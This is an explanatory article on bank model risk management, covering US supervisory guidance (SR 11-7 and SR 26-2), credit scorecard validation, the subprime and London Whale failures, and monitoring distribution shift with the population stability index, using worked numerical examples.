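# Effective challenge and ongoing monitoring in bank model risk management

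## Bank models and how they fail when conditions change

Model risk management is how banks find and limit the harm their own quantitative models can cause. Banks use these models to decide who gets a loan, value securities, set reserves against bad debts and estimate how much a trading desk could lose in a day. For fifteen years the main American text on the subject was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises banks, replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

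Under both texts, independent experts question a bank's models, and staff keep checking each model after it goes into use. How well this works depends a good deal on what has gone wrong. A coding mistake is in the model from the start, and a careful reviewer can find it. If conditions change after launch, the model is still exactly as its reviewers approved it, and evidence that it is failing may take years to appear.

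### How a credit scorecard works

The Federal Reserve and OCC define a model in SR 11-7 as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model has an input component (data and assumptions), a processing component (the calculation) and a reporting component, which puts the estimates into a form the business can use. A credit scorecard, which lenders use to rank applicants by how likely they are to default, has all three.

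The inputs to a credit-scoring model come from the application form, a credit bureau and, for existing customers, the lender's own records, according to *Comment* (Gayler, 2006), a credit-scoring practitioner's reply to an article on statistical classifiers. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes how these inputs become a score. A developer divides each characteristic of a borrower into ranges and gives each range a number of points. For example, credit utilisation, the share of a credit limit already in use, might be divided into above 90%, 50% to 90%, and below 50%. The score is the sum of the borrower's points across all characteristics. A typical model uses eight to fifteen characteristics.

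The points come from a logistic regression on past borrowers. For a general-purpose credit score, the developer typically takes people's characteristics at one date and looks at who fell seriously behind over the next 18 to 24 months. If *p* is the probability of default, the regression estimates the log-odds *s* = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) as a constant plus the points. Equivalently, *p* = 1/(1 + e^*s*), so log-odds of 2 mean a default probability of about 12%, and log-odds of 5.3 mean about 0.5%. The developer then rescales *s* to a more convenient range, such as the 300 to 850 of the widely used FICO score.

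The reporting component gives the lender that number and what it implies. Scores do separate riskier borrowers from safer ones. According to figures from FICO's maker, cited by the Federal Reserve, about 40% of new accounts held by people scoring below 520 fell at least 90 days behind or had an equally serious problem, such as bankruptcy. The share was under 1% among people scoring 760 or more.

SR 26-2 defines a model more narrowly, covering only "complex" methods and excluding simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no theory behind it. The exclusion does not apply to a scorecard fitted by regression.

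A hypothetical bank has 10,000 borrowers, and its scorecard sorts them into five bands. The developer found the shares and default rates below when building the model.

| Score band | Share of borrowers | Borrowers | Default rate | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 10% | 1,000 | 12% | 120 |
| 2 | 20% | 2,000 | 6% | 120 |
| 3 | 40% | 4,000 | 3% | 120 |
| 4 | 20% | 2,000 | 1.5% | 30 |
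| 5 (best) | 10% | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| All | 100% | 10,000 | 3.95% | 395 |

The overall default rate of 3.95% is the average of the five bands' default rates, weighted by each band's share of borrowers. The shares and the rates can each change after launch.

### Error and misuse

Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The Federal Reserve and OCC distinguished these two sources in 2011. Errors can enter anywhere from design to implementation, through a poorly chosen sample, a mistaken formula, bad data or a coding mistake. Misuse happens when a bank applies a sound model where it does not fit. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) had already listed examples for scorecards, including lenders using them for products, applicants or regions outside their original purpose without checking that they worked there.

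The 2011 guidance classifies the use of a model under changed conditions as misuse. A bank can take a model outside its proper environment on purpose, by launching a new product, or "inadvertently as market conditions or customer behavior changes", so it can misuse a model without doing anything differently. This makes the people who run the model responsible as well as those who built it, which seems to have been the intention. In OCC (2011), the news release that accompanied the guidance, the agency's senior economist Mark Levonian said that most car accidents are the fault of the drivers, not the cars, and blamed many recent model problems on improper use and weak governance.

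The comparison is fair for a bank that applies a mortgage model to car loans. It is less fair for changed conditions, because a driver can see the road bend, while a lender may go a year or more without evidence that its borrowers have changed.

### A change in who applies, a change in what a score means

Distribution shift is a change, after launch, in the data a model receives or in the relationship between its inputs and the outcome. For a lender, the first means a new mix of applicants, and the second means a new default rate among applicants with the same score.

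Suppose the invented bank advertises to riskier borrowers, and the shares in the five bands move from 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10% to 20, 25, 35, 15 and 5%. The default rate within each band does not change. Expected defaults rise from 395 to 520, a default rate of 5.2%, but the scorecard still predicts the default rate in every band correctly. Because the bank scores applicants on the day they apply, it can see the change as it happens and raise its cut-off, charge more or set aside larger reserves.

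Now suppose the mix stays as it was, but the default rates in the two worst bands double, to 24% and 12%. Defaults rise to 635, or 6.35%. When the bank lends, its applicants are still split across the bands in the usual 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10%, so every report on them looks normal. The scorecard still ranks people in the right order, but those in the two worst bands are now twice as likely to default as before.

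The overall default rate rises in both cases, so the bank can tell which has happened only by looking at default rates within each band. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) similarly notes that an unexpected number of defaults may mean that the model predicts badly or that the customers no longer resemble those it was built on. Terminology can obscure this distinction. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) contrasts "covariate drift", a change in applicants' features, with "label drift", a change in the default rate itself, but a new mix of applicants can produce both at once.

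Real cases are more complicated than the invented one. A marketing campaign that changes the mix may also bring in people who have the same scores as earlier applicants but differ from them in ways the application form does not record. Gayler warns that lenders change their systems and procedures at any time, which can make the data jump even when the applicants have not changed.

### Why the evidence comes late

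Measuring default rates within bands takes time. Gayler explains that a lender typically has to wait at least a year before a reasonable share of the loans that will fail have failed. The lender also needs months to gather enough applications, prepare the data and install the model, so the oldest data are commonly three years old when the scorecard is first used. Lenders commonly use a scorecard for another three years, by which time it may rest on behaviour from six years earlier.

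*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006), the article to which Gayler was replying, gives a real example. Hand had records of 92,258 customers who took unsecured 24-month loans from a large UK bank between 1993 and 1997. A rule built on data from just before that period made more mistakes over time, though its coefficients had not changed. Hand attributed this to changes in the customers. A rising error rate cannot show how much of the rise came from a change in the mix of customers and how much from a change in the relation between their characteristics and default.

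In the same data, the bank knows at once that a borrower who defaults early is bad, but it cannot call a borrower good until the 24 months are up. It would not have known the true outcome for its first 5,000 customers until it was considering about its 40,000th. By then, in Hand's test, a decision tree had begun to lose its advantage over a simpler model. The bank also never learns how the applicants it turned down would have behaved.

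Lenders refit their models every few months according to Hand, every couple of years for general-purpose scores according to the Federal Reserve, and less often still in Gayler's experience. Even frequent refitting has limited benefit, because each refit needs loans old enough to have defaulted. If the invented bank lends to 10,000 people a year and waits twelve months to count defaults, it will have made a second year's loans at the old rates before it has a full count for the first. With the doubled rates in the two worst bands, that means 240 unforeseen defaults in each year's lending.

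American subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, went through a change of this kind before the financial crisis. Lenders sold relatively few of these loans to investors from 1997 to 2000, and many more from 2001 onwards. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) fitted a default model to loans from the first period and used it to forecast defaults on loans from the second. The model forecast too few defaults, and the shortfall grew as sales to investors increased. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments. As a check, they fitted a model to part of the early period and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, and the errors averaged about zero.

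Rajan, Seru and Vig attribute the failure to lenders' incentives. A loan officer who expects the bank to keep a loan has reason to find out things that no form records, such as whether the applicant's job is secure or the house valuation is inflated. An investor who buys the loan cannot verify this "soft" information and will not pay for it, so lenders stopped collecting it. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), adds that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported characteristics even where unreported ones pointed to a worse borrower. As a result, borrowers with a given score were riskier as a group than before.

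Falling house prices also contributed to the forecasting error, but about half of it remained when the researchers refitted the model on a rolling window and allowed for later changes in house prices. The model had also forecast too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, while prices were still rising. Yet the rating agency S&P did not raise its own model's default predictions for loans without documentation until November 2007, when it increased them by about 60%.

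### From the 2000 bulletin to SR 26-2

Supervisors had rules for checking models well before that. The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000) called for independent review and for comparing models with other models and forecasts with later events. The agency had seen several banks suffer serious consequences from wrong estimates or from reading too much into a model's results, and many more escape large losses only by luck. According to a speaker at an OCC workshop, its examiners were already checking banks' validation processes in the years before the crisis. The basic rules and checks were therefore in place when the subprime models failed, which is a reason for caution about what such checks can do.

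SR 11-7, issued on 4 April 2011, extended the guidance from validation to the whole life of a model, including its use and governance. It also made a guiding principle of effective challenge, which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The FDIC adopted the text in 2017, and the OCC published a handbook for its examiners in 2021. In April 2026 the agencies withdrew all of this guidance, along with the 1997 bulletin on scorecards (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). They expect SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative AI, for which the OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a separate framework.

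### The people around a model

A scorecard's developer chooses the data and characteristics and fits the regression. Its owner, usually in the business unit that makes the loans, is accountable for the model's use and performance. Users, such as loan officers and credit managers, act on the scores.

The validator tests whether the scorecard does what its developer and owner believe it does. The OCC's handbook for examiners, *Model Risk Management* (2021), assigns this job to risk management staff who are independent of both. An internal auditor then checks whether the validators and owners have done their work, without repeating it. Bankers call the business units, the independent risk staff and internal audit the three lines of defence. The bank examiner works for the supervisor, outside these three lines, and judges how well the bank manages its models.

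### One loan and ten thousand

These people make two kinds of judgment. One is an override, a decision about a single case. For example, a loan officer learns that an applicant in band 1 missed payments during a long illness that is now over, and approves a loan that the scorecard would have refused. The officer and the scorecard may well both be right, because at a default rate of 12%, 88 of every 100 borrowers in band 1 repay.

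A validator checks whether the 1,000 borrowers in band 1 default at roughly the forecast rate, which can't be judged from a single loan. The Federal Reserve and OCC say that the purpose of comparing forecasts with outcomes is "to test the model, not individual forecast values".

The officer has facts about individual applicants that are not in the data, but little chance of noticing that the default rate has changed. An officer who handles ten band 1 loans a year should expect 1.2 defaults if the scorecard is right and 2.4 if the true rate has doubled, a difference too small to detect reliably in one year. Over 1,000 loans, the same change produces 240 defaults where the bank expected 120. The validator cannot miss that once the loans are old enough, but has no way of knowing which of the next applicants deserves an exception.

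In the subprime case, loan officers initially used soft information to judge individual applications and reject some of the bad risks that a credit score could not detect. The default rates that model developers measured in those years therefore reflected this screening. When the officers stopped screening, every file still had its credit score and loan-to-value ratio, so the loss of screening was visible only in the combined record of thousands of loans.

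## Effective challenge: who questions a model and what gives them force

Someone at the bank has to review that combined record and be able to get the model changed if it looks wrong. The job usually falls to the validator, and it is awkward because the developer knows the model better, the business unit makes money from it, and both lose time when the validator finds a problem. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that effective challenge depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

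### Incentives, competence and influence

Incentives give a validator a reason to look for faults and report them. The agencies relied mainly on separation, saying that validators should generally have no responsibility for building or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. They also suggested that banks tie validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased their review is. Even a validator who reports separately from the developers loses money by finding a serious fault if their bonus depends on clearing models on schedule.

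The agencies never required complete separation between the people who validate a model and those who develop or use it. They saw independence as a way to align incentives and wanted banks to judge it "by actions and outcomes". Developers and users may do some of the validation work, as long as an independent party reviews it critically and does further checks.

Competence means technical skill and knowledge of the business that uses the model. To review a scorecard, a validator has to understand both logistic regression and how loan officers take applications. This makes it harder to keep validators separate from developers, because the people who know a model best are the ones who built it. The agencies accepted the developer as an important source of information, but not as the only source or an objective one. A bank short of skilled staff can hire outside reviewers, but they need time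 to learn its data and systems, and someone inside the bank must still be able to understand and evaluate their work.

Influence is the ability to get findings acted on. Validators need explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate problems, and they need to report to someone with enough stature to get those problems fixed promptly. The agencies also wanted risk-control staff to have authority to restrict a model's use.

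Titles and reporting lines are some evidence of influence. A more practical test in the 2011 text is whether the bank can point to a pattern of actual instances in which validation led it to change a model or how it used one. An auditor can check this from the files. The test is imperfect because a bank can fill the record with trivial corrections, and a validator who reviews the work of very good developers will have few changes to show. Even so, a validation team that has reviewed a hundred models without prompting any changes needs to explain why.

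### Why users make one-sided challengers

Loan officers and traders see a model's output every day, and they have good reason to want one that works. The Federal Reserve and OCC considered their questions healthy when developers had to explain and justify a design in response. But the agencies expected this challenge to be weak when users' results don't depend on the model, when users think a correction would hurt their business line, or when they regard any change as expensive. Users also concentrate on the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance or pay.

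The most damaging weakness is that users seldom object to an error in their favour. Suppose the invented bank's scorecard forecasts a default rate of 8% in band 1, where the true rate is 12%, and 9% in band 2, where the true rate is 6%. With 1,000 borrowers in band 1 and 2,000 in band 2, it forecasts 80 and 180 defaults, or 260 in all, when the true total is 240.

Lending managers soon notice that they are turning away good customers in band 2, and they complain. Nobody complains about band 1, where the low forecast lets them make more loans. The developer corrects the mistake in band 2, which lowers the forecast for the two bands to 200 and takes the total from 20 defaults too many to 40 too few. If users are the only challengers, this will keep happening, and the bank's models will become too optimistic even if the original mistakes were random.

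The agencies added that users may wrongly believe model risk is low because decisions based on a model have turned out well. This mistake is especially likely in lending, because a bad loan earns interest like a good one until the borrower stops paying.

### One validation, from submission to decision

Suppose the developer now submits the scorecard for validation. The file should state the model's purpose and include the data, the reasons for choosing each characteristic, the regression, test results and known limitations. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and what it assumes. They also noted that developers who know a model well may not see the value of documenting it, and suggested that banks give them an incentive to do so.

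The validator begins with conceptual soundness, the quality of the model's design and construction. The validator checks whether the past borrowers in the sample resemble the people the bank will now lend to, whether the developer compared the design with alternatives, and whether there is support for the developer's judgments. If the sample came from branch customers and the bank plans to take applications online, the validator has a finding before running any tests.

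The validator next runs sensitivity tests, making small changes to the inputs and watching the output. Take a borrower who is using 90% of a credit limit and whose log-odds of repaying are 2, which means a default probability of about 12%. Suppose that crossing into the "above 90%" range lowers the log-odds by 0.8. At 91% the borrower's log-odds are 1.2 and the default probability is 23%, so one extra point of utilisation nearly doubles the estimate. The jump may reflect a real difference in risk, but the validator should ask how many borrowers in the sample were close to the threshold on either side.

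Changing several inputs together can expose interactions that single changes miss. If a recent missed payment also lowers the log-odds by 0.8, a borrower with both problems has log-odds of 0.4 and a default probability of 40%. Because the scorecard adds points, it assumes that each problem lowers the log-odds by the same amount whether or not the other is present. The validator can compare the 40% with the actual default rate among past borrowers who had both problems. The validator should also test extreme values, such as those of a borrower who has gone over the limit, because they show where the model stops being reliable.

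A benchmark is another model or data source that estimates the same thing as the model being checked. For credit risk, the agencies suggested models from vendors or industry consortia, and data from credit bureaus. For securities and derivatives, a bank can compare its everyday pricing model with one that is more accurate but too slow to run daily. Benchmarks matter most for models bought from a vendor, because the bank often cannot inspect their code.

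Suppose a bureau score puts the default rate in band 1 at 18%, while the bank's scorecard puts it at 12%. That is 180 expected defaults instead of 120. The validator has to find out why the two differ. The bureau may know about debts to other lenders, in which case the scorecard is missing something, or it may have fitted its score to a riskier population than the bank's, in which case the scorecard could be right.

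The 2011 guidance also warns that agreement between the two models can give "a false degree of comfort". Two models fitted to the same good years can both be wrong in the same way. A second model of subprime default built on loans from 1997 to 2000 would probably have made similar predictions to the one that Rajan, Seru and Vig tested, because loan officers were still screening borrowers when both sets of data were collected.

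The validator then writes up the findings and proposes what to do about each. For the invented scorecard they might look like this.

| Finding | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No online applicants in the sample | Development data | No use for online applications until the bank has suitable data |
| Unstable step at 90% utilisation | Estimate jumps from 12% to 23% | Developer to re-estimate the step within three months |
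| Band 1 forecast well below the benchmark | 120 expected defaults against 180 | Bank to plan for 150 until someone explains the gap |

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that finds significant deficiencies in a model should not use it, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are resolved. If they are too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model. If the bank can't carry out the necessary checks, for example because a new product has no history, it should tell users and senior management and put other controls in place.

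The findings need a plan for corrective action and someone to follow it up. The bank's model inventory, its central list of models, should record each model's restrictions on use, the people responsible for it, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. Control staff may temporarily let a model skip a normal step, but the agencies wanted deadlines and limits on such exceptions. They also expected banks to review every model at least once a year and to validate it again after any material change. Internal auditors should ask whether the validators have the right incentives to report what they find.

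A validator could have made all three findings on the invented scorecard on the day the developer submitted it. Problems caused by later changes are harder to find, because a validator cannot compare a forecast with defaults that have not happened yet. The validator can still ask what would have to stay true for the forecast to hold. For a subprime model in 2000, one such condition was that loan officers would keep rejecting bad risks that the credit score did not detect. It is unclear whether many validators would have thought of it.

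### What some firms questioned in 2007

Some large firms questioned their numbers before the subprime losses arrived. After the markets turned, supervisors from five countries sent a questionnaire to eleven of the largest banks and securities firms, and met their senior managers in November 2007. The Senior Supervisors Group published the results in *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). SR 11-7 was not issued until 2011, so this is evidence about challenge in general rather than about those rules.

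Most of the losses came from collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools bonds, in this case bonds backed largely by subprime mortgages, and divides the payments into slices called tranches. The "super-senior" tranche is the last to lose money. For example, if a pool holds $100 million and the lower tranches absorb the first $30 million of losses, the super-senior holders bear all losses beyond that. They lose nothing if the pool loses $30 million, and $10 million if it loses $40 million.

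Rating agencies gave these tranches Aaa, the same top grade as the safest company bonds. Some firms therefore used the low past volatility of Aaa company bonds in their risk models as a stand-in for that of the tranches, which had little price history. This was a bad benchmark because, as the Senior Supervisors Group explained, a super-senior tranche becomes more sensitive to defaults as the loans underneath it get worse, and CDOs in general are more exposed to shocks that hit all borrowers at once. The risk in a highly rated company bond depends more on the individual company.

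The firms that did better in late 2007 had doubted the credit ratings on securities and built up their own expertise to assess the underlying loans. The few that had valuation models for their super-senior holdings before the third quarter of 2007 could start selling or hedging early. These firms used the same values throughout the firm, for their own positions and their trading partners'. Once markets had seized up, some made traders sell a small part of a holding to see what price it would fetch. They also treated disputes with trading partners over the value of collateral as a sign that their own prices might be wrong.

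The firms with larger losses generally kept valuing these tranches at or close to face value while the underlying mortgages deteriorated. Some were reassured by the prices of newly issued securities, although hardly anyone was trading the ones they already held. Several of these firms had credit analysts elsewhere in the business with the competence to question the ratings, but did not use them to do so.

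The firms also differed in how much influence internal warnings had on senior management. At some firms, managers raised their concerns at the top level as early as the summer of 2006, which gave the firm up to a year to reduce its exposure while that was still cheap. At others, the discussion reached senior management only in 2007. Layers of hierarchy delayed or distorted the information. Risk managers at some firms also struggled to get senior managers to accept stress tests that assumed large price falls, because the scenarios seemed extreme.

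Formal independence did not distinguish the firms that avoided significant losses from those that did worse. The supervisors reported that the independence of risk management was "not cited as an issue" at the firms they visited. Risk managers at the firms that avoided significant losses had independence and authority, and also dealt directly and often with the heads of the business. Those at the firms that did worse had less contact with the business.

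That contact helped some of the better firms when conditions changed. They learned from their own consumer-lending units that default rates were changing, and used this to limit the mortgage securities they were collecting for new CDOs. They would have learned of the change much later from their trading models, which still relied on past prices. This is about the best evidence there is of human judgment catching a distribution shift in time, and it depended on people who had information that was not in the models' data.

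This evidence is not very strong, though. The supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they asked managers to explain their practices, and a firm that had avoided subprime securities by luck could easily remember having been sceptical. The review covered only eleven firms and ended before the crisis did. Some firms also recognised the risks and accepted them anyway, which better validation would not have changed. A follow-up covering the worst of the crisis, announced in the New York Fed's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Report on Risk Management Practices* (2009), still found underlying weaknesses in governance and incentive structures.

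### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's losses of 2012 are a more direct test, because SR 11-7 was already in force and the bank had a dedicated model review group. The losses arose in its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Traders there, including one nicknamed the London Whale, had built a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies default.

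The bank limited the office's risk partly by capping its value-at-risk (VaR), a loss that a trading portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. In January 2012, the office's growing position helped push the whole bank over its VaR limit for four consecutive days, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The bank temporarily raised the limit, and the office pressed for approval of a new VaR model. When the model took effect at the end of the month, the office's reported VaR halved, from $132 million to $66 million.

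The request for a new model was itself a challenge from users, of the one-sided kind that supervisors had described the year before. The office thought the old model overstated its risk, and it had a strong interest in being right. It was unlikely to have pressed as hard for a model that doubled the risk figure. The office's incentives were therefore skewed from the start, and an impartial check had to come from the reviewers.

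The bank's management task force described the review in its January 2013 report. The model's developer had never built a VaR model before. The calculation ran through a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next. The bank's Model Review Group knew this and considered the process prone to error, but it approved the model after limited back-testing. It also gave the office a list of improvements to make, some of which were never completed. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure from the office, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook operational flaws.

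One of the spreadsheets contained a formula error that lowered the VaR. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) treats it as an example of a very common problem. The developer meant to divide each day's change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, so the correct answer is 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the spreadsheet halved every movement.

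Halving every movement halves the measured volatility and, for a simple portfolio, the VaR. That matches the size of the reported fall in VaR, but the task force could not say how much of it the error caused, because the error may not have affected every instrument.

Anyone who worked through one day's figures with a calculator could have found the mistake. The reviewers also had the old model as a benchmark, and it gave a figure twice as high for the same positions. A gap that large called for an explanation before approval, even though the old model might have been the one that was wrong. The review fell short on competence, at least in the sense that nobody applied it to the formula. It also fell short on influence, because the reviewers correctly identified the manual process as a weakness but did not hold the model back until the office had fixed it.

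The people who might have questioned the model in use were also poorly placed to do so. Some of the office's risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge its practices, according to the task force's findings as reported by CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The office's risk committee met infrequently, and its new chief risk officer, appointed early in 2012, was still learning the job while the traders were building the position. These were failures of incentives, influence and competence respectively. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan Chase had already conceded that the office's judgment, execution and escalation of problems had been poor in the first quarter.

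Other measures did give warning. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. In February another of the bank's models projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as garbage. The eventual loss was at least $6.2 billion. In May the bank went back to the old VaR model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

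The loss can't be blamed on a spreadsheet. Even the correct VaR, $132 million, was about a forty-seventh of what the bank lost, so it gave little idea of the danger. But it would have kept the office above its limit while the traders roughly tripled the position, and somebody would have had to keep signing exceptions. The formula was also wrong from the first day, before any change in markets could affect it, and validation is supposed to be best at catching errors of this kind.

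### Rigour and organisational structure in the 2026 text

SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge but puts less weight on validators' place in the organization. The Federal Reserve and OCC, now joined by the FDIC, ask for appropriate expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and the standing to bring about change. They say the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The FDIC's *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* (2026) describes the revision as fitting model risk management to each bank's size, complexity and models.

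There is a reasonable case for judging a review by its quality rather than by the reviewer's reporting line. The 2011 text already judged independence by actions and outcomes, and the large firms of 2007 did not differ in formal independence. JPMorgan's separate review group still let the spreadsheets through. If three people at a bank understand its trading models, one of them may review a colleague's model better than an independent department that does not understand it. A rule about reporting lines can also lead a bank to satisfy examiners with an organisation chart and extensive paperwork.

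The argument for focusing on structure is that supervisors can check it in advance, while rigour is hard to see from outside. A supervisor can quickly find out whether a validator reports to the head of trading, but has to redo much of the validator's work, or wait for the model to fail, to find out whether the validator asked hard questions. Rigour also depends on incentives. The JPMorgan reviewers knew that the manual process was prone to error, so for that part of the problem they needed the power to make an impatient trading office wait more than they needed technical skill.

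SR 26-2 still mentions conflicts of interest, including misaligned incentives between developers and validators, but it omits several details that had given the 2011 conditions some force. It does not mention validators' pay, the test of actual changes made because of validation, the authority of control staff to restrict models, or the annual review. The agencies welcome users' questions and "constructive engagement", but they dropped the warning that users rarely object to errors in their favour. They also dropped the 2011 remark that spreadsheets are particularly prone to model risk. The new exclusion for simple arithmetic would not take a whole VaR model out of scope, but the formula in the London Whale case was simple arithmetic inside a complex model.

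Dropping the test of actual changes seems the hardest of these omissions to justify. The test was about results, which the agencies said in 2026 that they care about. It did not depend on organisational structure, and a small bank could meet it as easily as a large one.

The change may take time to show. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that banks and their service providers have relied heavily on the earlier guidance, and they are unlikely to dismantle their validation departments at once. SR 26-2 gives them more freedom to do so, because supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of model risk.

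The new text also says that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, provided that the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A trading desk over its VaR limit could misuse this exception by claiming that its need is urgent. But a closely monitored model that everyone knows is provisional might be safer than one that reviewers have rushed through validation and everyone then treats as approved.

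## Monitoring for changes in customers, products and data

Once a bank is lending with a scorecard, it has to keep checking that its customers, products and data still resemble those the developer worked with. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted this ongoing monitoring to start as soon as a bank put a model into production. They warned that if a bank's credit models don't account for a change in its lending standards, the bank can make costly mistakes before the models' performance visibly gets worse. They also thought checks were important in good times, when estimates of risk tend to become too optimistic.

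Monitoring can detect a broken data feed on the first day and a new mix of applicants within weeks, but missed payments take months to accumulate, and defaults take a year or more.

### Checking the data and the code

The 2011 guidance calls the first check process verification. Staff confirm that the inputs are still accurate and complete, that nobody can alter the model's code without approval, and that the system logs every change. They also review the reports the model produces for the business.

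Suppose a credit bureau starts sending credit utilisation as a fraction (0.95) instead of a percentage (95). The invented bank's scorecard treats 0.95 as 0.95% and puts the borrower in the "below 50%" range. It then estimates the borrower's default probability at 12% or less, when it should be 23%. The code still runs as its developer wrote it, but a daily count of borrowers in each range would expose the mistake at once because the two higher ranges would be empty.

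An input is harder to deal with when it arrives correctly but its meaning has changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* gives the example of a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and looks up everybody's credit record for a marketing campaign, every potential customer gains an extra enquiry and may look riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. A statistical check will detect the jump in enquiries, but a person has to find out what caused it.

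The same review advises lenders to monitor the raw data as well as the ranges. Average utilisation could rise from 55% to 85% while every borrower stayed in the "50% to 90%" range, and the scores would not change until many borrowers crossed 90% together. Lenders should also monitor each characteristic separately, because a change that raises scores can offset one that lowers them, leaving the average forecast unchanged.

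### The population stability index

To check the scores themselves, banks most often use the population stability index, or PSI. It compares the share of borrowers in each score band today with the share when the developer built the model:

PSI = Σ (current share − original share) × ln(current share / original share)

The sum runs over all the bands. Both factors are positive if a band has grown and negative if it has shrunk, so every change adds to the index, and growth in one band cannot cancel shrinkage in another. A bank can calculate PSI without waiting for defaults.

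*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the population stability index (PSI) and its customary thresholds to a 1994 text by Lewis. A PSI below 0.1 requires no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher may mean the bank has to rebuild the scorecard.

Suppose the shares in the invented bank's five bands have moved from 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10% to 16, 24, 36, 16 and 8%.

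| Score band | Original share | Current share | Difference | ln(current / original) | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 10% | 16% | 0.06 | 0.470 | 0.0282 |
| 2 | 20% | 24% | 0.04 | 0.182 | 0.0073 |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | −0.04 | −0.105 | 0.0042 |
| 4 | 20% | 16% | −0.04 | −0.223 | 0.0089 |
| 5 (best) | 10% | 8% | −0.02 | −0.223 | 0.0045 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0 | | 0.0531 |

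The PSI is about 0.053, so the scorecard passes. But at the developer's default rates, expected defaults have risen from 395 to 472, or 4.72% of borrowers. A bank that had set aside reserves for 395 defaults would be 77 short of the expected number.

PSI doesn't account for which bands are risky. If the shares had moved the other way, to 8, 16, 36, 24 and 16%, the index would again be 0.053, but expected defaults would have fallen to 344. A manager who sees only a green light on a dashboard can't tell these two cases apart, but an analyst can do so quickly by looking at the shares.

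### Sample size and the customary limits

The change in the invented bank's mix is far too large to be due to chance. The bank now has 1,600 borrowers in band 1, whereas in repeated samples of 10,000 borrowers from an unchanged population, that number would vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 30.

A formal test compares PSI with the values that chance alone would produce. When the population has not changed, PSI multiplied by the number of borrowers approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bands. With five bands, the product exceeds about 9.5 in 5% of samples. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) reproduced this figure by simulation. For 10,000 borrowers, the limit for PSI is therefore 0.00095. This limit assumes that the original shares are exact. If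 they also come from a sample of 10,000, chance affects both sets of shares and the limit doubles to about 0.002.

The invented bank's PSI is more than 25 times that, and the customary limit of 0.1 is about 50 times that. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated stable populations with ten equal bands, drawing a million samples at each of four sizes, from 1,000 borrowers to a million. None of the samples had a PSI as high as 0.1. A bank the size of the invented one will almost never get a false alarm from the customary limits, but it can miss a lot of real change.

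In small portfolios the limits fail in the opposite direction. Potgieter and colleagues found that with 50 borrowers, ten bands and no change, PSI exceeded 0.25 in about 24% of simulations. They also criticise the index for rarely reaching 0.25 in samples of 500 when the true value is 0.1. That seems a weaker criticism, because 0.1 is at the bottom of the range in which users of the rule are meant to investigate, and none of them would expect to rebuild a scorecard at that value.

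The PSI also depends on the number of bands. In an example from du Pisanie and Visagie, a scorecard starts with ten bands that each hold 10% of borrowers, and the shares later alternate between 5% and 15%. The PSI is then 0.275, high enough to call for a rebuild. If the developer had merged neighbouring bands into five, each would still hold 20% of borrowers and the PSI would be zero.

Switching to the chi-square test does not solve the problem, because in a large sample it rejects stability over trivial changes. If 130 of the hypothetical bank's 10,000 borrowers moved from band 3 to band 1, the PSI would reach about 0.002 and fail the test. Expected defaults would rise from 395 to 407, too small an increase for most banks to rebuild a scorecard.

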